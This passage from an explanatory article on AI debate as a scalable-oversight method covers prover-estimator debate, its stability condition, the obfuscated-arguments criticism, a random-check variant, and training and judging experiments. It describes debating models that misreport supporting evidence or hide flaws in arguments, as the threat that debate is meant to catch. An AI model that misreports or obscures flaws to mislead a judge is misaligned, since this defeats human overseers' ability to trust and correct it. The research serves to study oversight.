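In the first row, about a quarter of the supporting papers would have to be wrong to change the majority, while in the second row one would be enough. The third row is the worst case that Adams's theorem allows.

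The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows as ρ raised to the number of rounds. Five rounds require about a thousand debates if ρ is 4 and about 9.5 billion if ρ is 99. The larger figure equals the number of claims in the full argument, so in that case debate is no more efficient than checking every claim.

### Criticism and tests

Barnes raised this limitation in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post introducing the method. She praised the technical work but thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Arguments in which errors accumulate, such as proofs that need every step to be right, do not meet the stability condition. Irving agreed.

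One possible response, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, is for debaters to prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence, but say it is unclear whether judges can tell that evidence is independent. A judge who treated witnesses repeating one another as independent would overestimate an argument's stability.

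The main theorem has also changed since 2025. Its first version mistakenly defined stability using conditional probabilities of the subclaims. The corrected version of July 2026 uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, then replaced the estimator's probabilities with a simpler task, in which the prover states which subclaims are true. The opponent either shows that the argument is too sensitive, in which case the prover loses, or disputes a subclaim chosen at random. If the prover says that two-thirds of papers support a conclusion when most do not, it must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers it cites as support. Sixteen random checks of those papers would catch at least one misreported paper 99% of the time.

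This version works for each question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. Debates about highly sensitive arguments would therefore need more information about how people judge claims.

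Attempts to train models with prover-estimator debate have had little success so far. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters debate questions about long passages. Training penalised the estimator with the Brier score, but the estimator's calibration did not reliably improve. With the smallest model, its accuracy stayed at about 60%. The prover hardly changed its behaviour, and in one published debate its subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

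Guan and Hou say these results do not refute the method. They attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and how models learn, rather than to the models' small size. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because every model was small and the debates were short. They also did not test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, which is the problem the method is meant to solve.

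Ordinary debate has done better. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to tasks in code, logic and mathematics. It compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. An earlier version of the post, which did not include mathematics, reported that debate raised the judges' macro-F1 by 14 to 16 percentage points in three of five model pairings, including Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5, and made almost no difference in the other two, which involved less capable models.

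Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling whether an answer was right, and when the judge checked the answer in response to the criticism. Judges who just took the critic's word gained less.
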